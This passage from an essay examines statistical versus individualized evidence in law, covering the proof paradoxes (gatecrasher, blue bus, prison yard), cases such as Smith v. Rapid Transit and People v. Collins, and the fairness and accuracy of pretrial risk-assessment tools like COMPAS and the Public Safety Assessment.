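The theorem behind the illustration shows that, under these assumptions, a marker-counting tool does worse in the heavily policed area at any cut-off than it does in the other area at the best cut-off. The assumption most open to challenge is that extra policing adds markers only to harmless people. When Pollanen also gave violent people in the heavily policed area about a tenth more markers, the gap in hit rates narrowed from roughly sixfold to fivefold. The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen percentages, and no tool in use has a likelihood ratio near 56.7, so the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

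Broward County's records partly fit the theory. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, and among defendants not later arrested for violence, Black defendants were 2.9 times as likely to have been flagged as high-risk. ProPublica's likelihood ratios for violence, which also count medium scores, were 1.62 for Black defendants and 2.03 for white defendants. Yet the hit rate was slightly higher for Black defendants, 21% against 17%, because police re-arrested a larger share of Black defendants for violence, whereas Pollanen's theorem assumes equal base rates.

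We can't tell from records alone how much of that difference comes from policing, because the outcome is itself an arrest. If police watch one group more closely, they will catch more of its offenders, and flags on people in that group will come true more often in the records. This weakens reassuring findings such as one from Fulton County, Georgia, reported by Advancing Pretrial, which publishes research on the Public Safety Assessment. Researchers there found no evidence that the tool scored people of colour above their actual outcome rates. In Bernalillo County, by contrast, Severson and Ferguson found that the violence flag did no better than chance for Black defendants. The later study of two other New Mexico districts could not test this, because race was missing from 65% of its records.

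### Does the result hold up?

The base rates in these studies come only from people whom judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem, known as selective labels. If judges jail the most dangerous defendants, the true base rate and hit rate among everyone arrested are higher than the recorded ones.

Counting jailed defendants would have to raise the base rate several times over for current tools to reach a 50% hit rate. Suppose judges release 8,000 of 10,000 defendants, and 3% of those released are later arrested for a violent crime. If the 2,000 in jail were six times as dangerous, with an 18% chance each, the base rate for all 10,000 would be 6%. The likelihood ratio needed for a 50% hit rate would fall from 32 to about 16, and a tool with a ratio of 4 would have a hit rate of about 20%. For that tool to reach 50%, the overall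 base rate would have to be 20%, which means that 1,760 of the 2,000 people in jail would have been arrested for a violent crime if released.

This calculation keeps the likelihood ratio at 4, although that number also comes from released defendants. Judges may jail the flagged defendants who look dangerous and release those who look safe, which would make the flag seem weaker than it is. Pollanen replies that if judges are already picking out the dangerous people, courts have little need for the tool. But many of those judges had the score when they decided, and it may have helped them.

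Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses differences between strict and lenient judges in New York City to study what would happen if more defendants went free. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomized trial in Utah, where judges made their first release decision from paper files alone. The researchers obtained the same files, so they could compare released and detained defendants who looked alike to the judge.

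The limit is much weaker for common events. When 25% of defendants are re-arrested for any offense, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 is right half the time. In the two New Mexico districts, about 40% of defendants with the top score for new criminal activity went on to a new arrest or charge. But the more common event is also less serious. Among the Bernalillo felony defendants who picked up new charges, the most serious new charge was a misdemeanor or petty misdemeanor in 39% of cases. A flag can therefore be fairly reliable for an outcome that includes shoplifting but unreliable for violence.

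A hit rate below 50% rules out a tool only if 50% is the right threshold. Pollanen uses it as a familiar benchmark and doesn't claim that the law requires it. A flag that is right 11% of the time could still help a court decide whom to call before a hearing or whom to offer supervision. For detention, Pollanen recommends that courts not rely on a violence label with a hit rate below 20%, and that any report carrying the label state how often it is right. Both New Mexico violence flags have hit rates below 20%.

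To do much better, a court would need evidence that separates violent from harmless defendants far more sharply than a criminal record does. Pollanen doubts that records can provide such evidence, and opposes collecting more invasive data to make up the difference. But the case may already include other evidence, and likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose a witness reports that a flagged defendant has threatened someone, and such reports are ten times as common for defendants who turn violent as for those who don't. Combined with the tool's ratio of 4, the report gives a ratio of 40 and raises the probability of violence from 11% to 55%. If the witness took the remark for a threat only because the defendant had a record, the court would be counting the record twice, and the true probability would be lower.

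## Statistical and individualized evidence in court

Even if a tool were right about 99 of every 100 people it flagged, many lawyers and philosophers would still refuse to punish someone on the flag alone. They would call the flag statistical evidence, meaning evidence that describes a group the person belongs to but does not single the person out. An eyewitness report is individualized evidence because it concerns what this particular person did. Scholars have argued for half a century about why that difference should matter, mostly using three invented cases.

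### Three puzzles

In the gatecrasher case, devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so no spectator can prove having paid. The organisers sue John, who appears in a photograph of the crowd.

The law professor Laurence Tribe made the blue bus case famous. A bus injures a pedestrian, and nobody can tell whose bus it was. The pedestrian sues the Blue Bus Company, which runs 75% of the buses on that route.

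In the prison yard case, 99 of 100 prisoners suddenly attack a guard. The hundredth takes no part, but no evidence shows which prisoner that was. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred.

| Case | Probability against the defendant | Common reading of the standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gatecrasher | 70% | Civil: more than 50% |
| Blue bus | 75% | Civil: more than 50% |
| Prison yard | 99% | Criminal: 90–95% |

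The probabilities come from the versions of the cases in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, by the philosopher Lewis Ross, and the 90–95% for criminal trials comes from Gardiner. All three defendants are above the threshold, yet most people who consider the cases would let them all go. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) describes a stadium where 999 of 1,000 fans avoid paying. The probability that any given fan didn't pay is 99.9%, which exceeds a 99% threshold, and a larger crowd could exceed any threshold short of certainty. Lower standards have the same problem. Gardiner imagines police who know that under-age drinking is widespread at most student parties and therefore claim reasonable suspicion to search every young guest.

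Gardiner compares two lawsuits over a hit-and-run by a taxi. In one, the only evidence is that the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the town's taxis. In the other, Red Taxi and another company each run half the taxis, and the victim says the taxi was red. Tests show that the victim gets colours right 70% of the time in those conditions. The testimony makes Red Taxi's responsibility 70% likely, compared with 75% for the market share, but courts are much more likely to accept the testimony.

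### Two real cases

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on that street. According to its timetable, a bus that left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 would have been halfway through its trip by then.

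In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the trial judge ruled for the company without letting the jury decide, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ruling. The court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured Smith, but it required the jury to have an "actual belief" in her claim, derived from the evidence. It noted that although most men don't die of cancer, this doesn't prove that a particular man died of something else.

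The decision supports the puzzles less than its fame suggests. Nobody calculated a probability, and the court pointed out that private or chartered buses could also use the street. The court may simply have thought the evidence was weak.

In the other case, the prosecution did offer a calculation. In 1964 someone knocked Juanita Brooks down in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail, and a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The identifications of Janet and Malcolm Collins were shaky, so the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume a probability for each feature:

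- a partly yellow car, 1 in 10
- a man with a moustache, 1 in 4
- a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 10
- a woman with blond hair, 1 in 3
- a Black man with a beard, 1 in 10
- an interracial couple in a car, 1 in 1,000

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple, and Malcolm appealed.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six probabilities he multiplied. Multiplying them was also valid only if the features were independent, but many men with beards also have moustaches. Even a correct calculation would have given only the chance that a random couple fits the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

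If 12 million couples might have been in the area, on average one of them would fit the description. There is about a 37% chance that none fits, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Since at least one couple did fit, the chance that there was another is 26 in 63, or about 41%, which agrees with the court's figure of over 40%.

*Collins* is a warning against bad statistics. The court saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law, and most of its objections would not apply to the prison yard hypothetical, where nobody disputes the numbers.

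### Wells's experiments

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people treat statistical and individualized evidence differently. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit brought by Mrs. Prob, a colour-blind woman whose dog was killed by a bus. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the case in detail.

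One group learned that Blue accounted for 80% of the buses on the road. Another group learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that the attendant's entries were right 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Average estimate that Blue was responsible | Share finding Blue liable |
|---|---|---|
| Blue has 80% of the traffic | 80% | 8.2% |
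| A log that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 67.1% |

Both groups understood the odds, so a misunderstanding of the odds does not explain the difference. Wells then tested tyre-track evidence. When an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's, most participants declined to hold Blue liable. Most did hold it liable when the official reported believing that a blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that was right 80% of the time.

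Wells thought jurors asked whether the verdict would change their view of the evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was wrong, but the traffic figures would still be true. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé replicated the effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999) but found that this explanation failed. They also ruled out a simple preference for human witnesses, because participants accepted a computer program's conclusion just as readily. Their best explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily picture a grey bus killing the dog, though this accounted for only part of the effect.

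These experiments show how people judge, but not that they judge well. Tripp calls the pattern a grave error that probably lets liable defendants off. Most philosophers who write about the puzzles have tried to justify the pattern.

### A causal link to the act

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that individualized evidence is causally connected to the act. A theft can cause the evidence, such as the thief's fingerprints, or the evidence can be a cause of the theft, such as a gambling debt. The two may also share a cause, as when the same rage leads a defendant to abuse a police officer and later attack a pedestrian. In the taxi lawsuits, the taxi's colour causes the victim's belief that it was red, but Red Taxi's market share has no such connection to the crash. Thomson thought that a causal connection gives a kind of guarantee that odds alone cannot.

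Gardiner tests this theory on a case that Michael Blome-Tillmann invented. Oppy walks past a concert, sees a crowd going in without paying, and joins it. The managers find that 80 people attended and 10 paid. The large number of gatecrashers helped cause Oppy's act, so it should count as individualized evidence under Thomson's definition. But it is the same sort of statistic that seemed inadequate against John. A defender of Thomson can say that the statistic explains Oppy's act only if Oppy noticed the crowd, and evidence of that would be evidence about Oppy.

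Thomson's distinction has trouble with innocent defendants. If a witness honestly picks out the wrong person, that person committed no crime that could have caused the witness's belief, so the testimony would not be individualized evidence. A court would have to know whether the defendant was guilty before it could tell which kind of evidence it had. Jurors also do not follow the distinction exactly. The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment came from the accident itself, but participants treated them much like the traffic figures.

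### Evidence that tracks the truth

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that bare statistics are not sensitive to the truth. A court's finding is sensitive if, had it been false, the court would not have made it. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, the Blue Bus Company would still run 75% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still rule against the company. If the taxi in the other case had been green, the victim would probably have said so. DNA evidence is also sensitive, because an innocent person's DNA would almost certainly not have matched.

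Courts have a practical reason to care about sensitivity, because it affects people's incentives to obey the law. If the organisers can win against anyone in the seats, paying doesn't protect John from a lawsuit, so the law gives him no reason to pay. Similarly, a prisoner who expects everyone in the yard to be convicted has no legal reason to stand aside.

The main difficulty with sensitivity is that no false verdict can be sensitive, as Ross points out in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. Suppose several honest witnesses with a clear view all mistake a stranger for the defendant. The court convicts, and seems right to do so on that evidence. But the verdict is not sensitive, because it is false and the court reached it anyway.

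Incentives can also be a reason to accept statistical evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same drug, which was later found to cause cancer, and the plaintiff could not show which company had made the drug that harmed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes how the court used market shares to assign liability. If courts always refused such evidence, makers of identical drugs could expect to escape liability whenever patients couldn't tell the products apart.

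### What would need explaining

Martin Smith's theory starts from what we would have to explain if a verdict were wrong. In one of his cases, 100 televisions leave a shop during a riot, 99 of them stolen and one bought. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the 100 and says he bought it. If he is telling the truth, we need no special explanation, because somebody had to be the one customer. But suppose a witness reports seeing Joel climb out through the shop's broken window. If Joel is innocent, the witness must have lied or made a mistake, and we would need to explain why.

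Smith says evidence gives a claim normic support when an explanation of this sort would be needed if the claim were false. He thinks courts should convict only on evidence that gives this support. The evidence in all three puzzles fails the test, since 300 people did pay, a quarter of the buses belong to someone else, and one prisoner took no part.

DNA evidence also fails the normic support test. Testers know that unrelated people occasionally match by coincidence, so a coincidental match needs no special explanation, however rare it is. Smith accepts that a DNA match alone cannot justify a conviction. Marcello Di Bello worries that the test would also exclude fingerprints, whose errors experts understand equally well. Blome-Tillmann raises the opposite problem by describing cases in which bare statistics do give normic support. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts that such cases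 exist and tries to save the theory by allowing that statistics sometimes meet the standard of proof.

### Knowing that someone is probably guilty

Someone who holds one ticket in a huge lottery has almost certainly lost, but most philosophers would say the person doesn't know this before seeing the result. A newspaper report of the winning number can give them that knowledge, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. Many philosophers conclude that a high probability is not enough for knowledge, and some add that courts should convict only when they know the defendant is guilty.

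Nobody can know something false, so under this rule the court that trusted the honest but mistaken witnesses acted wrongly. Sarah Moss avoids the problem by arguing that people can know probabilities. On her account, a civil jury must be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must amount to knowledge. A criminal jury must know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply know that the defendant is guilty.

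Moss's solution works only if jurors in the blue bus case do not know that the company is probably responsible. This is hard to accept if everybody agrees on the 75% figure. A juror could reply that the evidence supports exactly 75% and that nothing is missing from the belief. Moss therefore still has to solve the original puzzle of what a bare statistic lacks.

### Possibilities a court may not ignore

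Gardiner proposes that a standard of proof determines which possible errors the evidence must rule out. The evidence must exclude relevant possibilities, but not remote ones such as an unknown identical twin. A stricter standard makes more possibilities relevant. In the blue bus case, a court cannot properly ignore the possibility that the bus belonged to another company, and the market share does not rule it out.

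The relevant alternatives account needs a rule for deciding which possibilities are relevant. Mistaken identification is a common cause of error, so a witness's honest mistake looks like a relevant possibility, and a lone witness can seldom rule it out. If the court may ignore that possibility because it is improbable, then relevance depends on probability, and the possibility that the defendant is the one innocent prisoner in a hundred would be easier to ignore. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* concludes that none of the leading accounts it examines, including this one, meets every requirement for a solution. It suggests that no theory of knowledge or justification is likely to solve the puzzle alone, and recommends asking which values courts should protect.

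### Adding statistics together

Ross's *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* tests all these theories by adding more statistics to the blue bus case. Investigators find tyre marks that only one brand of tyre could have made, and 90% of Blue's buses have that brand, compared with 5% of Red's. They also find a hubcap of a type fitted to 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. If the two features are independent, the odds against Blue are:

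3 × (90/5) × (96/2) = 2,592 to 1

That is a probability of 99.96%. Each item is a statistic about a group of buses, but it is hard to believe a court should award the pedestrian nothing. Ross does the same with the prison yard example, in which one recaptured prisoner's DNA matches the main profile on a blade from the scene, with a one in ten million chance of a random match.

Thomson's supporters could say that the tyre marks and hubcap are causal traces of the accident, and so are not merely statistical evidence. But Wells's participants did not treat tyre tracks that way. Ross proposes that jurors judge evidence by fitting it into a story, and that the extra details help them form one.

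### What probabilists say in reply

Legal probabilists hold that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability, and some of them would accept the verdicts that most people resist. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a conviction or a civil ruling.

Their first point is that ordinary evidence relies on generalizations too. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (Guerra-Pujol, 2015) applies this to *Smith*. If a witness had identified the bus as Rapid Transit's, it could still have belonged to someone else, because witnesses make mistakes. A jury believes the witness partly because people with a clear view are usually right. Fingerprint examiners likewise rely on how rarely two people share a pattern, even if they announce a match without giving a number. In one statistical model, the chance of a random fingerprint match is about 1 in 400,000. Ross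 notes that it would be odd if a court could convict when the examiner declares a match but not when the same examiner states those odds.

Courts already convict on statistical evidence in cold-hit cases, in which police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), an American appeals court held that a DNA match alone can support a guilty verdict, but only if the location, quantity and type of material are inconsistent with casual contact and the chance of another source is one in a quintillion.

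Weaker matches need more care. A one in ten million chance of a random match does not mean the defendant has a one in ten million chance of being innocent, for the reason given in *Collins*. In a country of 60 million people, about six people would match by coincidence, though most of them would have been nowhere near the crime. American appeals courts have been more willing than philosophers to accept cold hits, and there is still no legal consensus on them.

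Refusing accurate evidence also means more wrong verdicts. Courts would make 300 mistakes if the rodeo sued everyone in the seats and won every case, and 700 if it lost every case. Acquitting all 100 prisoners would leave 99 attackers unpunished, while convicting them all would punish one innocent person. People usually object that the state must not convict someone it knows to be innocent. But if it convicted 100 defendants in separate trials, on evidence that was right 99% of the time, it would also expect to convict about one innocent person. In the prison yard, though, it would be certain of this and could say which hundred people included the innocent one.

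In civil law, refusing statistical evidence also leaves injured people without compensation. Ross argues elsewhere that justice sometimes requires courts to rule on bare statistics, even with a substantial risk of error, and gives lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence as examples.

### Missing evidence

Other probabilists agree that the defendants should win, but don't attribute this to a flaw in probability. David Kaye argued in 1979 that a court should be suspicious of a plaintiff whose only evidence is a market share. Drivers, repair records or passengers could have provided more evidence, and the plaintiff may have left something out because it was unhelpful to the case. The court should therefore put the probability below 75%, perhaps below 50%. Dale Nance holds that a plaintiff should lose when the case lacks evidence that a court would reasonably expect to see.

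This is a good explanation of *Smith*, where someone could have asked whether anybody had chartered a bus that night. It doesn't explain the prison yard puzzle, which stipulates that no further evidence exists. It also doesn't explain Wells's result, because his participants put the probability at the full 80% given the traffic figures and still refused to find the company liable.

In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) criticizes the puzzles themselves. Courts normally start with a specific act and look for whoever did it, rather than starting with a person and asking whether that person committed some loosely specified act. The gatecrasher and prison yard cases leave the act vague, since nobody alleges that John climbed a particular fence or that a prisoner struck a particular blow. The criticism doesn't apply to the blue bus case, which starts with one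 particular accident. The distinction also affects likelihood ratios. In a worked example in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), a profile has a likelihood ratio of 40 for guilt of the specific crime, about half its ratio for guilt in a generic sense.

### Changing how probability enters the verdict

Edward Cheng proposed in 2012 that courts compare the two sides' stories instead of applying a fixed threshold. The seating figures would be the same whether or not John paid, so they do not favour either story. In the earlier formula for violence flags, they correspond to the odds before the flag, 7 to 3, and nothing corresponds to the flag itself. Cheng thinks a case should rest on evidence that changes the odds. Christian Dahlman replies that, under plausible assumptions, even bare statistics have a likelihood ratio well above 1. A plaintiff could also argue that "John did not pay"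 counts as a story and is the more plausible one.

Comparison does help with a separate problem for thresholds. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent claims and shows each to be 70% likely. The chance that both are true is only 49%, so the plaintiff would lose. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) multiplies the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 for each claim and gets 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. This result depends on comparing the chance that both claims are true with the chance that both are false. The chance that at least one is false is still 51%.

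In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) tries to keep probability thresholds by being stricter about which probability the court uses. He combines Thomson's causal analysis with formal methods of causal inference, and concludes that standards of proof reduce to probabilities but statistics alone cannot supply those probabilities.

The blue bus case shows why a court might need more than the statistics. The 75% figure describes buses on the route, but the court needs to know which company's bus caused this accident. If Red's buses cause four times as many accidents per bus as Blue's, the odds for Blue are 75 to 100, a probability of 43%. To reach a verdict from the market share, the court has to assume something about how accidents happen. It is less clear what a causal model would add in the prison yard case, where 99 is already the number of people who took part.

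Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, adds a stability condition, under which a court should convict only if it is rational to believe the defendant guilty and that belief would hold up as more facts came in. Beliefs based only on statistics tend to be unstable, because one good witness who saw the prisoner standing by the wall could overturn them. But according to the encyclopedia, most people would be no more willing to convict if they were guaranteed that no such witness existed.

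### What is settled about verdicts on past acts

The experiments leave little doubt that people can accept a probability and still refuse the verdict it seems to require. A court that relied only on the probability would therefore often decide differently from a jury. Whether the jury would be right is still in dispute.

Calling evidence "statistical" doesn't settle whether it can support a verdict. Enoch and Spectre wrote in 2019 that they work from examples of statistical evidence and may never find a definition. The dominant view among philosophers has been that statistics alone cannot support a verdict, however small the chance of error. Ross's combined cases are an argument against that view, but Ross also rejects the opposite extreme, that bare statistics are always acceptable, because some, such as those about race or sex, raise moral objections. The disagreement matters for lone DNA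 matches and for civil claims that can't be proved any other way.

Most of the proposed reasons also concern evidence that a past act may have left behind, such as a trace or a memory, so whether they apply to predictions is a separate question.

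## Predicting what a person will do

A juror who thinks "she probably did it" is unsure about something that has already happened. The accused either did it or didn't, so the probability measures only what the juror doesn't know. But probability can also be part of the content of a claim, as the philosopher Susan Haack has pointed out. A judge at a bail hearing who thinks "she will probably do it" is describing the defendant's risk, and could be quite sure about it.

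Other cases also depend on a probability. A patient may sue a doctor whose mistake cut the chance of surviving an illness from, say, 60% to 40%. The patient has to prove the lost chance, and survival rates among similar patients are the obvious evidence. At a bail hearing, the state has to show that releasing the defendant would be dangerous, but it doesn't have to show that the defendant will commit a crime.

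The prison yard puzzle therefore has less force against forecasts. The court has to decide whether this prisoner joined the attack, and a 99% chance that he did leaves that question open. A bail judge wants to know how likely violence is, so an 11% forecast, if accurate, answers the question.

The judge can still doubt the number, since two equally accurate tools can disagree about the same person. A court may be able to conclude only that the defendant's risk is probably high, and the standard of proof applies to that uncertainty. Haack's distinction also doesn't explain why proving a risk should be enough to justify locking someone up.

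### Some burglary or this burglary

*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* distinguishes the claim that a person has committed or will commit some burglary from the claim that the person committed a particular burglary. Suppose people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. A record then seems to have a likelihood ratio of about 80. If a matching shoe size had already made a suspect's guilt 50% likely, the record would raise that probability to 99%.

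That calculation assumes that this burglary is like burglaries in general. The paper tests the assumption with four invented settings, each accounting for a quarter of all burglaries.

| Setting | Burglars with an earlier conviction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
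| All four together | 74% | 74 |

A court that applied the average figure to a daytime burglary in a wealthy area would make the evidence look nearly twice as strong as it is. If the court didn't know the setting, it couldn't justify any figure. The paper concludes that a profile is little or no evidence that someone committed a specific crime.

These numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Even a ratio of 40 would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 98%. A record would be worthless as evidence only if burglars were no more likely than other people to have one. The 1% may be the weaker assumption, because police often look first at known burglars, so an innocent suspect may be far more likely to have a record than an innocent member of the public.

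The distinction works better as an account of bail. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* conjectures that people object less to profiles before trial partly because the judge is asking whether the defendant will commit any future offence. Statistics about people with similar records bear directly on that question, but they are much less informative about whether the defendant will attack a particular person next Friday. For that, a judge would want evidence such as a documented quarrel with the intended victim, which concerns a particular crime even though the crime is still in the future.

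People also treat precautions differently from accusations. Someone who walks into a high-crime area may reasonably become more alert, but if a robbery takes place, they have no good reason to seize whichever bystander looks local. Like the precaution, pretrial detention is based on what might happen, but it harms a defendant far more than a passer-by's alertness harms the neighbours.

### The freedom to choose otherwise

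Many philosophers object to detaining someone on the basis of a forecast, even an accurate one. Ronald Dworkin wrote that such detention denies a person's "claim to equal respect as an individual". R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, accepts that an observer may think someone in a high-risk group very likely to turn to crime. But the person still decides whether to do so, and Duff argues that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise.

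Benjamin Eidelson gives a more detailed account of treating someone as an individual, which Sabera applies to criminal justice in *Beyond “Fairness”*. It has two conditions. The character condition requires us to see a person's past decisions as their own. The agency condition requires us to recognise that the person can reflect on and control their desires, including violent ones. Eidelson allows the use of statistics if they draw on what the person has chosen to do and leave room for a different choice in future.

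One reply is that a forecast denies nobody's freedom. An 11% chance of violence leaves an 89% chance that the defendant will not be violent, and people often predict their friends' choices without insulting them. Jorgensen argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that predicting that someone will offend may not be disrespectful, but harming them because of the prediction is, unless the evidence is robust enough that new information would be unlikely to change the conclusion. A score based on a few recorded facts rarely meets this standard, since news that the defendant has just moved away from a violent partner, for example, could change the conclusion.

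Sabera applies the objection to an extreme case, asking whether a time traveller should kill the young Hitler, and answers no, because the boy has not yet done anything to deserve it and could still choose differently. Sabera would let courts today order preventive detention in rare cases of grave danger, based on highly suspicious acts and never on a prediction or group membership. Many such acts, such as preparing an armed robbery, are already crimes.

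Even someone who has bought a gun and a mask can still turn back, so stopping them also means acting before their last chance to choose. If the agency condition ruled that out, the police could prevent almost no crimes. The better argument for Sabera's rule is that this person has already made some of the relevant choices, whereas a defendant who gets a high risk score for being 19 has not.

### Facts that people can foresee and avoid

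Jorgensen bases the right to be treated as an individual on fairness. The criminal law imposes burdens on everyone, such as the risk of a police stop or a mistaken conviction. A person should bear more than their share only because of what they have chosen to do, and other people's crimes are not a reason to add to it. Jorgensen therefore sets three conditions for using any fact as a predictor:

- People must be able to control it.
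- They must know that the authorities use it, and roughly how, so that they can avoid it or campaign against its use.
- If it brings unavoidable extra burdens, the people who bear them must gain enough in return.

The Public Safety Assessment meets the second condition because anyone can read how it assigns points. It fails the first where it counts age, because people can't choose their age. Leaving age out, however, would make its predictions less accurate. According to Jorgensen, a crude rule that uses only date of birth and the number of earlier convictions predicts re-arrest better than COMPAS, which uses up to 137 facts.

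An AI forecaster, by contrast, can consider a person's recent choices, but it may look for different facts each time, so nobody can know in advance what will count against them. Jorgensen raises a similar problem with machine learning that searches for unexpected patterns. If a model links a harmless habit to crime, people who picked up the habit years ago suddenly become suspects. The effect is much like that of a law that punishes acts committed before it passed.

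Police often argue that criminals would avoid any predictor they knew about. Jorgensen answers that this matters only if they can easily do so while continuing to offend. Publicity may help when the predictor is part of the crime. If buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, know that police are watching, someone planning a bombing may give up, while a farmer can keep paperwork showing that the purchase is legitimate.

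Sabera doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what people control from what they don't. COMPAS asks about friends and feelings of discouragement, both of which seem personal, but someone who grew up in a heavily policed area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. This is a problem for borderline facts, but hardly for age, which no one controls. Jorgensen expects few existing tools to pass in any case, and sees more promise in predicting fraud and wage theft, where each crime has more victims and extra scrutiny harms suspects less. Sabera thinks it would be perverse to watch fraudsters more closely than killers.

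### Why only people under arrest?

The fairness question is most pressing when two people have the same forecast but only one of them faces a charge. Mayson argues for a parity principle, under which the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for general dangerousness than to restrain anyone else who poses the same risk. The principle doesn't cover detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses, since those dangers arise from the prosecution. A charge may be good evidence of danger, but a forecast that includes the charge already accounts for that evidence.

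Some defend treating defendants differently on the grounds that they are probably guilty and have therefore lost some of their protection. Mayson replies that fewer than 70% of felony arrests in America lead to a conviction. If guilt is the reason for taking someone's liberty, the state should have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a bail hearing doesn't attempt that.

Another defence, from Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen, is that once the state has a dangerous defendant in custody, it is directly responsible for any harm that follows release. Mayson responds with the examples of a nurse leaving quarantine after treating Ebola patients and a juror going home after weeks of court-ordered isolation. If either commits an assault a week later, nobody blames the state for letting them go, because it had no right to keep them. Laudan and Allen assume that the state does have a right to keep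 defendants, which is the point in dispute.

Arrest does alert the state to danger and save it from having to find the person. Mayson estimates that detaining ten defendants before trial costs about $403,000, and that finding and arresting ten other people would add at most $9,000. On these rough figures, the added expense raises the risk at which detention is worth its cost only from 33.6% to 34.4%.

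The courts have not clearly settled the matter. The *Salerno* majority gave weight to the defendants' arrest when it upheld the Bail Reform Act. But in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected the indefinite detention of a man who had been acquitted as insane and was no longer mentally ill. It contrasted Louisiana's scheme with the strict limits in the federal Act. Mayson reads this as a sign that *Salerno* depended more on those limits than on the defendants' status.

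There is still a good reason to confine this power to people under arrest. Police need probable cause before a judge can consider the score, so a government can't work down a list of its citizens. This protects everyone else from a dangerous power, but it doesn't show why the person in jail should bear a burden that an equally dangerous neighbour escapes. Treating the two alike could mean releasing the defendant or detaining the neighbour, and the right choice depends on whether danger alone can ever justify detention.

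### Quarantine

Quarantine suggests that a probability can sometimes justify coercing someone who has done nothing wrong. Health authorities confine people who have been near an infection, even though most of them may never fall ill. The evidence is often purely statistical, such as a seat on the same flight as a patient. Anyone who thinks respect for persons forbids all detention without fault has to explain why quarantine is acceptable.

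The usual explanation for treating quarantine differently from detention for a predicted crime is that a virus spreads whether or not its carrier wants it to. Quarantining people doesn't imply that they are untrustworthy, and the threat of punishment can't deter an infection. A defendant's future crime, by contrast, depends on a decision they haven't yet made, and the criminal law already gives them a reason not to commit it.

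Quarantine also involves a forecast about people's choices, since health officials would not need to order it if they trusted every exposed person to stay at home. But it applies to everyone who was exposed, however responsible they are. It also usually lasts only as long as the disease takes to appear, and a test may end it sooner. A defendant detained before trial may wait more than a year, and no test can show that the defendant has stopped being dangerous.

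If quarantine is the model for detention, it supports treating detainees better than most jails do. People confined for the public's benefit, without blame, have a strong claim to decent conditions and to payment for lost wages. Mayson raises the possibility of paying everyone the state detains before trial. A government that refuses to pay them is treating them more like convicts than like quarantined patients.

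### Judges and psychiatrists generalize too

Defenders of risk-assessment tools point out that a judge's own prediction is no less statistical. A judge who detains someone for being young, unemployed and addicted to drugs is relying on beliefs about what such people tend to do. Researchers have compared the tool's forecasts with what happened, while the judge may never have checked their own predictions that way. Treating like cases alike also requires a judge to decide which features of a case matter and ignore the rest.

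There is a lot of evidence that formulas predict better than experts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces this evidence from studies of parole in the 1920s to modern reviews that combine many studies. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to the pattern in the 1950s, and it has held up since. It applies when there are few possible outcomes and the relevant facts are machine-readable. Re-arrest meets these conditions, but whether counselling would calm a particular family dispute may not.

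Current tools have only a limited advantage over people. In a 2018 study that Jorgensen describes, untrained people who read seven facts about each defendant were right about 68% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. They also did slightly better on racial disparities. But they saw the same sort of summary that a formula uses, whereas a judge also sees the defendant's clothes and manner, which may mislead as easily as they inform.

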